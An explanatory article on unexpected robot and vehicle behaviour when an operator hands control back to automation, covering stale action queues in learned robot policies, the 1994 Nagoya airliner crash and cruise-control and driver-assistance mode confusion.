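# Surprises when control passes back from a human operator to robot autonomy

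## What happens when a robot gets control back

Robots that work on their own sometimes get stuck, and a person called the operator then steps in, on site or remotely, to drive, correct or advise them. The operator takes control from the robot's software in a takeover and returns it in a handback.

For example, a robot arm packing cups into a crate might catch its gripper on the crate's rim and jam while lowering a cup. The operator takes control, lifts the arm clear, sets the cup in its slot, opens the gripper and hands control back. Instead of fetching another cup, the arm returns to the rim and presses its empty gripper down where it jammed. The machine isn't broken, but its software may have resumed a path from before the jam, or its internal record may still list a cup in the gripper, and the operator could see neither the path nor the record.

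Researchers call such an event an automation surprise, a term that comes from airline cockpits. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) applied it to situations in which something the autopilot does or fails to do surprises the crew. By that definition, a robot arm that stays still when the operator expects it to move also causes an automation surprise.

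### Ways for a person to step in

Teleoperation, in the strict sense, means directly controlling the motion of a robot or vehicle from a distance, with a joystick, a steering wheel or a small copy of the robot's arm that the operator moves by hand. In remote assistance, the machine controls its own motion. SAE International's standard J3016, which supplies much of the vocabulary of self-driving, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote person gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation its automated driving system (ADS) cannot manage. The ADS is the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without a human driver. However, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf et al., 2026) uses "teleoperation" for every kind of remote operation, and the SAE standard avoids the word because the literature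 defines it inconsistently.

Shi and colleagues also describe event-based remote driving, in which the ADS requests a remote driver, who drives for a limited time or distance and then hands the task back. This is a full handback. In remote assistance, a person never steers, so strictly there is no control to return. But the vehicle still meets a situation it cannot manage, receives a human answer, and continues according to its own processing of that answer, so most of what can go wrong in a handback can go wrong there too.

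Operators and robots can also divide control in two ways. In traded control they take turns. In shared control both act at once, and software combines their inputs into one command. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$a = \beta\, a_{\text{human}} + (1-\beta)\, a_{\text{robot}}$$

Here $a$ is the command sent to the motors, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the operator's share of authority. Under traded control $\beta$ is always either 0 or 1, and the handback is the moment it drops from 1 to 0, after which every command comes from the robot instead of the operator. Under shared control $\beta$ might stay at 0.3 for a whole task. The robot's choices then affect the motion throughout, and the operator adjusts to them continuously, so there is no sudden takeover.

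Some systems offer both full takeover and shared control. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a method for correcting two-handed robots, has a full-takeover mode for substantial recoveries and a "copilot" mode in which the robot stays in charge while the operator adds small local corrections. Sharing control does not necessarily improve outcomes, though. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) found similar outcomes when people steered a simulated telepresence robot with a button that switched control and with a joystick that reshaped the robot's path.

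### Policies, action chunks and unfamiliar states

Many current robot arms run on a policy, a learned program that maps what the robot senses to its next actions. Engineers commonly train it on recordings of people teleoperating the robot through the task. For example, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, built a system for correcting household and tabletop robots. Its policy for a single arm receives two camera views, the seven joint angles and the last gripper command. For every thirtieth of a second, it returns a target angle for each joint and a command to open or close the gripper. The inputs don't include a plan or a record of which steps are finished.

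Such a policy usually predicts an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. In the general scheme given in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the policy predicts $H$ actions, the robot executes the first $B$ of them ($B \leq H$), and the software then queries the policy again. The single arm in I3L executes eight actions between predictions, which takes a little over a quarter of a second. Because a chunk predicts what the robot will do next, the software can also show a preview of the motion before the robot moves. At a handback, a chunk predicted before the release is a problem because it starts from a pose that the arm may since have left.

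An out-of-distribution state is a situation unlike those in the policy's training data. The policy still returns an action there, but the action is unreliable, and each error can move the robot further from the situations in its training data. Ordinary demonstrations contain few jams and rescues, so an operator may leave the arm in a pose that looks good to a person but that no demonstration passed through. For each of eight tasks, Ai and colleagues gave the policy 100 extra recordings, either complete demonstrations or corrections collected over four rounds, when an operator stepped in because the policy was failing. In the six tasks on real robots, people made the motions themselves. In the two simulated tasks, a script generated the motions, and a person decided only when to interrupt the policy and when to let it resume. The demonstrations raised the success rate by an average of 32.7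 percentage points, and the corrections raised it by 68.3. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, starts the policy in the middle of a disturbed task and scores whether it can continue from there.

### From letting go to moving

In a handback, the operator's input ends, and the robot senses the scene again, interprets what the operator did or said, keeps or recomputes its goal and plan, and moves. A surprise can start at any of these five steps.

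It can be hard to detect when an operator has let go. Operators of the I3L arms hold a copy of the robot's arm with a touch sensor in the grip, and letting go returns control to the policy. A brief shift of a finger could be mistaken for a release. Ai and colleagues therefore set the release threshold well below the touch threshold and made the software wait before acting on a release, for 0.5 seconds on the single arm and 0.3 seconds on a larger two-armed mobile robot. Their software also treats a disconnected sensor, or touch data more than half a second old, as no touch. If a cable came loose during a correction, the policy would therefore regain control while the operator was still holding the grip, unless another input was active. Operators can also let go too early. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a training method for dexterous robots, the operator releases control once the system is back in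 a recoverable state, so the operator must judge what the policy can recover from.

The robot then needs a current picture of its surroundings. Some robots keep a scene model, a stored record of where things are, what the gripper holds and which steps are done. Unless the robot senses the changes the operator makes by hand, this record goes out of date, which is how an empty gripper could still count as full in the cup example. *PRTS* (2026), a robot control system tested against people who disturb the work, treats recovery as observing the new state and dropping old assumptions about which steps are complete. Even a policy without a scene model can go wrong. The I3L single-arm policy receives the last gripper command, not a measurement of the fingers. If the fingers jam half closed, that number still indicates a closed gripper, and only the camera images can correct it.

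A robot cannot tell what the operator meant just by looking at the scene again. An operator who lifted the arm off the rim could have meant "approach from higher up", "stay away from this crate" or nothing beyond this one jam. By 1997, researchers working on traded control had pointed out that a robot needs to know what the human did. During a run, the I3L policy does not infer what the operator meant, because corrections reach it only through retraining after each round of collection. An operator who has just shown the arm a better approach may therefore watch it repeat the old one a minute later. Remote assistance depends almost entirely on interpreting the operator, since the vehicle has to turn an answer or a few clicked points into a manoeuvre. The answer can also be wrong, as happened with a robotaxi and a school bus in Austin, Texas.

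The robot then either resumes its old plan or makes a new one. The old plan may be stale, meaning that the robot computed the goal, path or queue of commands before the operator acted and it is no longer right. For the single arm, Ai and colleagues discard all pending plans at takeover and again at release, request a new prediction from the corrected scene, and hold the arm still until the prediction arrives. *PATCH* (2026), which monitors robot arms for trouble, instead freezes the robot with its grasp and its policy's context intact while a person or another robot clears the problem. The robot resumes the original policy once the area has stayed clear for a set time.

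Both choices make sense, because the robot in PATCH can stay where it was while somebody removes an obstacle, whereas the I3L operator has moved the arm itself. But a new path may not be enough. In the cup example, the cup is already in its slot, so the goal is out of date along with the path, and a new path to the old goal would lead the arm straight back to the rim.

After a handback, the arm will jump if its first target is far from where the operator left it. Ai and colleagues address the same problem at takeover by shifting their mobile robot's commands gradually from the policy's to the operator's over two seconds. If the first moves after a handback go wrong, the operator usually takes over again soon afterwards, which is called a re-intervention.

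Self-driving vehicles can run a check before they resume driving. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, knew of no publication that described the teleoperation process, so they asked nine experts to describe it step by step. In remote driving, the experts said, the operator brings the vehicle to a safe state and requests self-driving. The vehicle checks its confidence, approves the request and takes over the driving, and the operator watches until the two disconnect. In remote assistance, the vehicle may return to self-driving by itself once it is back on the path it had originally planned. The experts described how the process should run, which is little evidence of how often it runs that way. They also assumed that the original path would still be a good one.

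### What the operator has to predict

Meanwhile, the operator is predicting what the robot will do. Woods and Sarter traced automation surprises to a gap between what users think the automation is doing and will do, and what it is about to do. One source of the gap is the mode, a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input. For example, letting go of a grip could make the robot keep moving in one mode and stay put in another. The user may have chosen the wrong mode, or the system may have changed mode by itself based on how it interpreted the user's inputs and its surroundings.

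They found that pilots seldom noticed the gap from their displays. Pilots usually noticed it when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then there might not be enough time to recover. A robot arm working close to a person's hand may leave even less time.

According to Woods and Sarter, the risk of surprise is highest when three conditions hold at once: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have an incomplete picture of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it will do next. A handback easily meets all three. Letting go is a kind of instruction, but it conveys only that the operator has finished, not what the robot should do next. An operator busy steering the arm has had little chance to follow what its software was computing. And a robot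 that doesn't preview its motion gives feedback only by moving. The evidence for these conditions comes from simulator studies, surveys and incident reports involving pilots, so applying it to robot arms is an argument from analogy, though I think the analogy is close.

Wolf and Diermeyer had experts rate 57 pieces of information from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary) for each stage of the process. For the return to self-driving, "who is in control" averaged 2.0 in remote assistance and 1.8 in remote driving. The vehicle's predicted path averaged 1.0 and 1.6, lower than during the teleoperation itself, although an operator who knows the vehicle is in control may still not know where it will go. These averages are rough because they come from groups of four and five raters.

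### Why takeover has had more attention

Research on cars has mostly looked at the opposite step. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers and concluded that the field had concentrated on transitions in which the car asks the driver to resume control within a limited time. They also found "takeover" and "handover" used in conflicting ways, which makes work on the return to automation harder to find. A single meta-analysis of takeover time, cited in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), covered 129 studies. By contrast, Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), which timed 26 drivers in a simulator switching in both directions, was probably the first in-depth look at the switch from manual to automated driving, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's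 *Over to You, Automation* (2017).

Robotics research also focuses more on operators taking over than on robots getting control back. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found only 12 that used traded control, the arrangement with a distinct handback. They describe the key to such systems as the trigger by which a robot recognises that it needs help. In a few of the systems they cover, the robot instead watches the operator work and takes over once it is confident of finishing the job. None of these reviews compares the number of handback studies with the number of takeover studies, so the size of the imbalance is unknown.

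Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, suggest that researchers studied the car-to-driver switch so heavily mostly for safety, because a driver who responds late may crash. They argue that a driver who chooses to switch the automation on is usually in a less critical position, since both driver and car are able to drive. That reasoning suits cruise control on a clear motorway, but not a robot that needed help because it could not go on, since the operator may have got it moving without fixing what stopped it. Lu and colleagues add that whoever gives up control should first make sure that the other side can handle it. *AutoIntervene* (2026) builds that check into software, which returns control to a robot arm's policy only when the policy's proposed actions again have enough support.

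## Re-engaging automation in aircraft and cars

Turning automation on may usually be less critical than taking over from it, but in 1994 an airliner crashed at Nagoya, Japan, 87 seconds after its crew turned the autopilots back on.

### China Airlines flight 140

This account comes from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese inquiry, which used the flight data and cockpit voice recorders. An Airbus A300-600R was arriving from Taipei with 271 people aboard. The first officer had switched off both autopilots about two and a half minutes earlier and was flying the approach by hand.

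At about 1,070 feet the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever. In a go-around, the aircraft abandons its landing, adds thrust and climbs away. The lever sits below the knob of the thrust levers and moves in the same direction as fingers closing around the knob. Thrust increased, and the flight director changed to go-around mode. The flight director is the guidance system whose mode the autopilot adopts when it comes on. The aircraft stopped descending and drifted above its landing path. The captain told the first officer that he had triggered the lever, then said "disengage it".

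Thirteen seconds after the slip, both autopilots came on. The flight director was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots entered that mode too and commanded a climb while the first officer was pushing the control wheel forward to get back down.

Two sets of surfaces on the tail control an airliner's pitch. The wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged flaps at the back of the horizontal stabilizer. The autopilot can also tilt the whole stabilizer, a slow adjustment known as trim. While the first officer's push on the wheel overrode the autopilots' control of the elevators, the autopilots trimmed the stabilizer nose-up from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees, close to its limit, in about 18 seconds. The stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so tilting the stabilizer by one degree affects pitch much more than moving the elevators by the same amount.

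At first the two inputs cancelled out and the aircraft flew level. When the first officer reduced thrust, it began to descend, as the crew wanted. The voice recorder three times picked up a sound that the Commission took to be the first officer's trim switch, but that switch has no effect while an autopilot is on.

The first officer turned the autopilots off after 31 seconds. The stabilizer stayed where it was, and he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. Eight seconds after the autopilots went off, automatic stall protection added thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took the controls, pushed the wheel fully forward, then gave up the landing and called for a go-around with high thrust. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, and the aircraft slowed, stalled and hit the ground beside the runway, killing 264 people.

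### What the crew had wrong

The Commission could not establish who switched the autopilots on, or whether the captain had asked for it. It suggested that the crew engaged them to regain the landing path, intending to select land mode and let the autopilots fly it. On this aircraft, pressing the land mode button does not cancel go-around mode. Pilots first have to select another mode for both lateral and vertical guidance, and the Commission inferred that the crew had used only the land button.

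If that is right, the crew engaged the autopilots mistakenly expecting them to capture the landing path and descend. The crew knew that go-around mode had come on, because the captain had mentioned the lever eight seconds earlier, but they appear to have wrongly thought that it had gone off again.

This explanation doesn't cover the next half-minute, though. Twelve seconds after engagement the captain read the mode correctly from the display and told the first officer that he was using go-around mode, and he repeated the warning 15 seconds later, yet he still wanted the wheel pushed forward. The Commission offered three possible reasons, and which one is right can't be determined from the recordings. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on, he may have assumed that the first officer had since cancelled the mode, or he may have thought that a pilot could overpower the autopilot,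 as his experience on the Boeing 747 might have suggested. The A300 does let pilots assist the autopilot with the wheel while it is capturing a landing path, which could have encouraged the third belief.

Little in the cockpit would have corrected these beliefs. The original design sounded a tone, called the whooler, while the stabilizer was moving. The British regulator had asked Airbus to reduce excessive use of the tone during automatic landings, but Airbus silenced it whenever an autopilot was flying. The Commission thought that a continuous tone would have alerted the crew to a major change in the aircraft's configuration.

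Three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, had also left aircraft badly out of trim. Airbus had already issued a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus labelled it "recommended", and China Airlines planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. The China Airlines aircraft was roughly 900 feet above the ground when its autopilots came on, so the modification would probably have switched them off within moments.

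### The resume button

Cruise control has the same problem with a single stored value, the set speed. Pressing "set" makes the car hold its current speed. Braking suspends the control but leaves that speed in memory, and pressing "resume" makes the car return to it. "Resume" therefore re-engages the automation with a target from earlier in the drive, which the driver may have forgotten.

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) analyses an incident in which Asaf Degani was the driver. On a rainy night he set the cruise control at 40 mph in slow traffic. When the rain stopped he pressed the accelerator, and after about ten miles at 60 he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. He took his exit and lifted his foot, expecting to coast down the ramp and turn slowly into a junction. When the speed dropped just below 40, the cruise control took over again, although he had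 done nothing but lift his foot, and the car surged into the junction, which happened to be empty.

To find out why he couldn't have seen this coming, they modelled car and driver together as a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. It has five states:

| State of the cruise control | Speed in memory | Who controls speed | What hands control to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
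| Off | No | Driver | Nothing, until the driver turns it on |
| On, no speed set | No | Driver | Pressing "set" |
| On, after braking | Yes | Driver | Pressing "resume" |
| On, driver pressing the accelerator | Yes | Driver | Speed falling to the stored value |
| On and holding speed | Yes | Car | Already in control |

Degani was in the situation in the table's fourth row but acted as though he were in the first or second. The car had no cruise display, and the switch stayed at "on" whether or not a speed was in memory. Even a driver who had memorized the table could not have predicted what the car would do when he lifted his foot unless he also remembered what he had done ten miles earlier. Andre and Degani argue that a display should supply that information so the driver doesn't have to remember it. Degani's later book *Taming Hal* (2003) traces mismatches between users' and machines' models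 of a task in devices from alarm clocks to airliners.

A driver sets her cruise control to 70 mph on a motorway, brakes for her exit and drives through a town at 30. Wanting to rest her foot, she presses "resume", thinking that it will hold her present speed. The stored speed is still 70, so the car accelerates. Even at a gentle 1 metre per second squared, it reaches about 41 mph after five seconds and 70 after eighteen. If she had pressed "set", the car would have stayed at 30. "Resume" can also slow a car unexpectedly. If she had stored 40 in the rain, braked, and later pressed "resume" at 60 in fast traffic, the car would have slowed by 20 mph in front of any vehicles behind her.

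The cruise control worked correctly in each of these cases. The stored speed was sensible when the driver set it, but the road changed afterwards. Robot controllers can similarly keep old goals and paths.

### Drivers who mistake what came back on

Drivers of newer cars can re-engage more than a set speed. Under Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Under Level 3, it drives itself without supervision in limited conditions until it prompts the driver to take over. Many cars also offer manual driving and cruise control, so a driver has to know which function, if any, is on.

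Letting go of the steering wheel has had different results in different brands of car. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that when the driver steered, Nissan's lane centering stayed on, Tesla's switched off, and General Motors' paused until the driver stopped steering. A driver used to the General Motors system could therefore wrongly expect a Tesla to resume steering after they let go of the wheel. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, at the time of the study, Ford and Nissan kept this support on while the driver steered within the lane, but Tesla and General Motors did not.

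Two papers from the same set-up report on drives in such cars on a public highway near Gothenburg, Sweden. Sixteen regular drivers, all used to adaptive cruise control, each drove a modified Volvo for about 45 minutes. Level 2 was the car's own system. For Level 3, a researcher hidden in the back seat drove the car. The same button turned Level 2 on and off, and Level 3 needed a long press on two buttons at once. When Level 3 ended, the car went to manual driving, so drivers who wanted Level 2 had to switch it on again.

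Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) reported in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* that drivers switched Level 2 off without meaning to and were confused about the mode after leaving Level 3. A single on-off button is risky for such drivers, because a driver who wrongly thinks the function is off will turn it off by trying to turn it on.

Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, counted 64 errors. Of these, 25 were cases of mode confusion, made by eight drivers. Some drivers kept supervising in Level 3, and at least one let go of the wheel in Level 2. Another 37 errors, from only five drivers, were actions that the situation did not call for, including attempts to switch on Level 3 where the car didn't offer it. Some of those drivers had read about automated cars in the media and assumed they could engage the function whenever they wanted.

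Each driver used two displays, an older one and a redesign that gave clearer cues about the mode and the driver's responsibilities. Drivers made 31 errors with the older display and 33 with the redesign, including 10 and 15 cases of mode confusion. Novakazi and colleagues concluded that drivers' prior beliefs about the automation caused much of the trouble, and that clearer feedback alone may not fix it. The study can't show that the redesign was worse, because it had only 16 drivers, a handful of them made most of the errors, and it wasn't intended to rank the displays. It does suggest that a better display doesn't guarantee fewer errors. The counts cover every kind of mode confusion, so they don't give a rate for mistakes at re-engagement.

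Earlier work found the more basic mistake of believing that automation is on when it isn't. Kim and colleagues cite a 2020 study of Level 2 cars by Wilson and colleagues, in which drivers thought the car was in automated mode while they were responsible for the driving, and a 2018 study by Banks and colleagues, in which drivers failed to engage an autopilot feature properly. In a 2003 simulator experiment by Furukawa and colleagues, some participants predicted that an active adaptive cruise control would not accelerate, which is close to Degani's mistake on the ramp.

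### What designers can change

The simplest remedy is to show the stored target before the driver re-engages. Nissan's 2025 owner's manual for the Juke describes a display that keeps a cancelled cruising speed on the screen in grey until the driver presses the resume switch. The driver in the town would see a grey 70 while doing 30, so she would not have to remember the stored speed, though she would still have to look at the display. A car could instead discard the stored speed after a few minutes, but then a driver who had braked for a long queue would have to set it again.

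A mode is harder to display clearly than a speed, because the operator has to work out what the mode will do. At Nagoya, the display showed go-around mode throughout, and the captain read it aloud twice. But the crew had no clear indication, when they switched on the autopilots, that the autopilots would climb. Labelling a control with the result of pressing it, such as "climb" or "follow the landing path", would show operators that result when they press it, which is when the mistake happens. Robots can also preview the motion itself.

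After the crash, French investigators recommended studying a change that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot overrides it in land or go-around mode. The US National Transportation Safety Board wanted an override to disconnect it in every mode, and an alert whenever the stabilizer moved. These measures limit the harm when the crew has misread the mode, which seems wiser than relying on displays alone, given the Gothenburg results.

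The automation should also confirm whether engagement succeeded. According to *Resuming cruising speed at more than approximately 30 km/h*, a page of Kia's owner's manual, the resume switch has no effect once the car has dropped below about 30 km/h. A driver who presses it at 25 km/h and takes her foot off the accelerator is coasting, and she may not be able to tell from the car's behaviour. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Dutch government, gives the example of a driver who thinks adaptive cruise control is slowing the car for traffic when an incline is slowing it. A refused press therefore needs a different signal from a successful one.

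When two people share the controls, both need that signal. The Nagoya voice recorder captured no definite call that the autopilots were coming on, and the captain may never have known they were on. The Commission recommended that China Airlines standardise the words crews use to give, carry out and confirm instructions, and improve how pilots check mode changes with each other.

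## Resuming an old plan or target

A car's cruise control stores one set speed, and pressing "resume" restores it. A robot arm can store information about what it was doing before a takeover in several places: a saved trajectory, its motor controller's target, a queue of predicted actions, its policy's memory and the current step of its task. Clearing one leaves the others, so a handback can go wrong even if the software's designers had thought about the problem.

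### Where the old intention stays

A stored trajectory is a list of joint angles, each with a time, that a motion planner computes before the arm starts moving. If an operator takes over halfway, the second half stays on the list. Software that continues down the list moves the arm from wherever the operator left it to the next point, then through the remaining points to the old goal.

The motor controller keeps a set-point, which is the pose it is holding or moving towards. Many arms use impedance control, in which the controller pulls the arm towards the set-point like a spring, harder the further away the arm is. If somebody moves the arm while the controller is off, and the controller comes back on with its old set-point, it immediately pulls the arm back towards that pose.

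A forum post, *Possible engine bug between trials*, describes this happening in a simulator that scores teams' robot programs. Between trials, the simulator switched the controller off, moved the arm to its starting pose in a single step and switched the controller on again. The controller was then supposed to adopt the arm's current pose as its set-point, but it apparently read the joint angles before the simulator had applied the move, so it adopted the pose from the end of the previous trial. Before the team's policy had sent any command, the arm lunged 170 to 180 mm back towards that pose, with its speed capped at about 0.25 m/s. In one recording, the gap between the arm and its set-point was 171 mm just after the move and still 18 mm about 1.7 seconds later. Users in another thread, *Reset Issues*, described similar movements, and one wrote that the arm could hit something.

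A handback can follow the same sequence, although no person was controlling these arms. Something other than the controller moves the arm, and then the controller takes over with a set-point that may predate the move.

A learned policy adds a queue of predicted actions that the arm has not yet executed. *Running a trained policy* is a study of the code of LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library from the company Hugging Face. In the usual arrangement it describes, the software queries the policy again only when the queue is empty, and nothing empties the queue when a person takes over.

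Some policies also take past observations as input. The single-arm policy that Ai and colleagues used receives two consecutive observations for each prediction, a thirtieth of a second apart. If the first came from just before a takeover and the second from just after the release, and the operator had moved the gripper 12 cm in between, the gripper would appear to be moving at 3.6 m/s, which is unlike anything in the demonstrations.

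A program that runs a task as a sequence of steps may keep a counter for the current step. Hugging Face's LeRobot guide to recording corrections, *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection*, advises operators to complete the current subtask while they have control. That produces useful training data, but a robot with a step counter would then repeat the subtask unless somebody advanced the counter.

### Forty leftover actions

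In a hypothetical example, a policy predicts 50 actions at a time and the arm executes them at 50 per second, so each chunk covers one second. The arm is lowering a cup into a crate when it catches the rim. After 10 actions, the operator takes over, lifts the gripper 12 cm straight up with the cup still in it, and returns control. The software has not changed the queue, so 40 actions remain, or 0.8 seconds of motion.

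If the actions are absolute positions, the next one is a point near the rim, 12 cm below the gripper, and the arm has one control step to get there:

$$\frac{0.12\ \text{m}}{0.02\ \text{s}} = 6\ \text{m/s}$$

A speed limiter would normally prevent that jump. At the simulated arm's 0.25 m/s cap, the operator would instead see the arm sweep back 0.12 m, undoing the correction in 0.12 / 0.25 = 0.48 seconds.

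The limiter slows the arm but not the gripper. If the queue keeps advancing on schedule, 24 of the 40 actions go by during the sweep. If the fifteenth action opens the gripper, it runs 0.3 seconds after the operator releases control, when the arm has covered 7.5 of the 12 cm, so the cup drops from about 4.5 cm above the intended height.

If the actions are relative moves, each one is a small step from the arm's current position, so the arm doesn't jump. It replays 0.8 seconds of motion from a starting point 12 cm too high and opens the gripper 12 cm above the place the policy predicted. The motion looks normal and stays within the speed limit, so the operator may not notice the mistake until the cup falls.

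Some policies use a hybrid, in which every action in a chunk is an offset from the arm's pose at the start of the chunk. The software adds that pose back to get a position, so leftover actions behave like absolute positions and sweep the arm back. A LeRobot bug report, *Relative-action postprocessing uses the wrong anchor state when action queue is enabled*, describes code that added the latest pose instead, which distorted every queued action after the first. The report's suggested workaround is to queue only one action at a time. This would also leave no stale actions at a handback, but the policy would have to make a new prediction for every step. A large policy can take about 100 milliseconds per prediction, according to *Running a trained policy*, and the arm in the example needs an action every 20 milliseconds.

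A robot can mix position and velocity targets. Ai and colleagues' mobile robot takes target angles for its arms and torso but velocities for its wheeled base. It executes 15 actions per prediction at 30 actions per second, and the base can move at up to 0.3 m/s along each axis. If the robot still executed all 15 old actions after a handback, the arms would swing back to their old positions while the base rolled up to 15 cm further along each axis.

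The example also assumes that the queue stays unchanged while the operator is in control. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, the software keeps querying the policy on schedule during a human correction. A queue refilled this way would hold actions predicted at most one query interval before the release, so the arm would have moved much less since the prediction. The error would be smaller, but not zero if the operator was still moving the arm at the last query.

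Twelve centimetres is a large displacement, but smaller mismatches can also matter. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, switching a robot hand directly to the operator's hand pose at takeover often made it drop its tool or release the trigger.

### How blending carries old actions forward

Large policies are so slow that a robot would keep stopping if it waited for each prediction. In asynchronous inference, the robot executes one chunk of actions while another program, often on another computer, predicts the next. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes how the robot combines each new chunk with what remains of the old one. By default, LeRobot's robot-side program requests new actions when half a chunk is left.

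This arrangement creates a second source of stale actions, because a prediction can be in progress when control changes. Suppose the software clears the queue at takeover. A chunk requested 50 milliseconds earlier arrives 50 milliseconds later, and the software adds it to the empty queue, where it may wait until the handback. A chunk can also arrive late at release, and it may start from a pose the arm passed through during the correction. Clearing the queue at both takeover and release helps, but the software also has to reject any prediction based on an observation from before the release.

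*Running a trained policy* also describes how LeRobot's prediction server saves computation by skipping an observation if the joint angles are close to those in the previous one. The comparison ignores the camera images. If an operator takes a loose cable out of the crate and puts the arm back almost exactly where it was, the server could treat the new view as a duplicate and leave the old actions running. An empty queue overrides this filter, which is another reason to clear the queue at a handback.

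Temporal ensembling smooths the motion by averaging. The software queries the policy at every step, so it accumulates many overlapping predictions for the same moment, and it executes their weighted average. LeRobot offers this for a policy called ACT, with a default weight for prediction $i$, counting from the oldest, of

$$w_i = e^{-0.01\,i}$$

Older predictions therefore count for more. With chunks of 50 actions, a policy that has been running for a while averages 50 predictions at each step. If the software freezes these at takeover and picks them up again at release, the first action after the handback combines 49 old predictions with one new one. The new prediction's share is

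$$\frac{e^{-0.49}}{\sum_{i=0}^{49} e^{-0.01\,i}} \approx \frac{0.613}{39.5} \approx 1.6\%$$

For the arm in the example, if the new prediction starts at the gripper's current position, the first target is still about 11.8 cm away. After 25 steps, or half a second, the predictions made since the release have only 44% of the weight, and the last old prediction drops out after one second.

Real-time chunking also smooths the joins between chunks. Hugging Face's *Real-Time Chunking (RTC)* explains that the software passes the unexecuted remainder of the old chunk to the policy along with the new observation. While the policy generates the new chunk, a guidance term pulls its first steps, typically 8 to 12, towards that remainder. In normal running, this prevents jerks when the old and new chunks disagree.

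After a handback, the new prediction differs from the old plan because of the operator's correction. If unexecuted actions from the old plan are still in the queue and guide the new prediction, it will start by bending back towards the old path, even though it is made from fresh camera images. At 50 actions per second, ten guided steps last 0.2 seconds, but the rest of the predicted chunk may continue from wherever they led. The first prediction after a release should therefore not be guided by any leftover actions, even though the join will be less smooth.

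### Clearing the queue and the memory

Discarding pending actions, as Ai and colleagues do on their single arm, is the most direct remedy. Their software also clears the policy's observation history at takeover. In *RESETTLE* (2026), software instead of a person corrects the policy. At each correction, it discards the pending actions, executes a single recovery action, and returns control to the policy with a fresh observation.

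Documentation for recording tools is less specific. In LeRobot's guide, the operator pauses the policy, corrects the robot and returns control, after which the policy "resumes autonomous execution from the current state". Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* describes an option, on by default, that smooths the transition when the operator pauses the policy or starts a correction. Neither page explains what happens to the queue or the policy's memory when control returns, though the code may clear both.

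*Clear action queue when environment is reset*, an early change to LeRobot's code, added a function for emptying the queue, with a note that programs should call it whenever the environment resets. A human correction does not reset the environment, and Hugging Face's guide emphasizes continuing the same episode afterward, so a program that followed only the note would keep its old queue through the handback. Keeping the queue can also be deliberate. In LeRobot's continuous recording mode, where no person intervenes, the queue and the policy's hidden state carry over from one episode to the next because the robot never stops to reset.

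Clearing a policy's memory is more of a trade-off than discarding its old planned actions, because the operator's correction makes those actions wrong but leaves past observations accurate. A robot that has searched two of three drawers needs to remember which ones. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), which tests policies by altering their stored history partway through a run, points out that a cleared memory soon fills up again from later observations. In one policy, Mem-0, these include a new "anchor" observation. After a handback, a policy like this would have a record that begins in the middle of the task.

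Keeping the policy's memory suits cases where the arm has not moved. The hold in *PATCH*, for example, preserves the policy's context while someone clears an obstruction. When the operator has moved the arm, the software could instead keep recording observations during the correction so that the history has no gap, but the policy would need to have been trained on histories that include human motion.

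It is hard to tell how much clearing the queue improves results, because Ai and colleagues compared training data, training methods and operators without isolating the effect of discarding old plans. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *LIBERO-MAX*, testing 14 policies in simulation without an operator. They ran each of 8,000 cases twice, with identical actions until the gripper came near an object. Then, in one run, they made a change such as moving the target, shifting the camera or inserting an obstacle. These changes lowered success rates by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the policy.

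Zhang and colleagues define stale-action exposure as the number of queued actions a robot executes after the change and before its next observation. Six of the policies had the traces needed to count it, and their averages ranged from 2.02 to 7.47 actions. These averages are far below the 40 actions in the constructed example because these policies executed short chunks.

Stale actions did not explain all the failures. In a separate test with three policies, Zhang and colleagues found 84 cases that a policy completed with either the original camera view or a view shifted from the start, but failed when the view shifted midway. In 13 of these, no old action ran after the shift, so clearing the queue could not have helped. The other 71 included at least one stale action, but that doesn't establish that stale actions caused the failures, and the team did not test cancelling the queue when the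 view shifted. A handback probably makes each stale action more harmful than in these simulations, because the operator has moved the arm as well as changed the scene.

### Holding still and checking the start

The obvious choice for a robot with an empty queue is to hold its current pose until the next prediction arrives. Ai and colleagues apply the same idea to the motorised copy of the robot's arm that the operator holds. At release, their software sets the copy's target to its measured pose before the copy starts following the policy again, so that it doesn't snap back while someone is still touching it.

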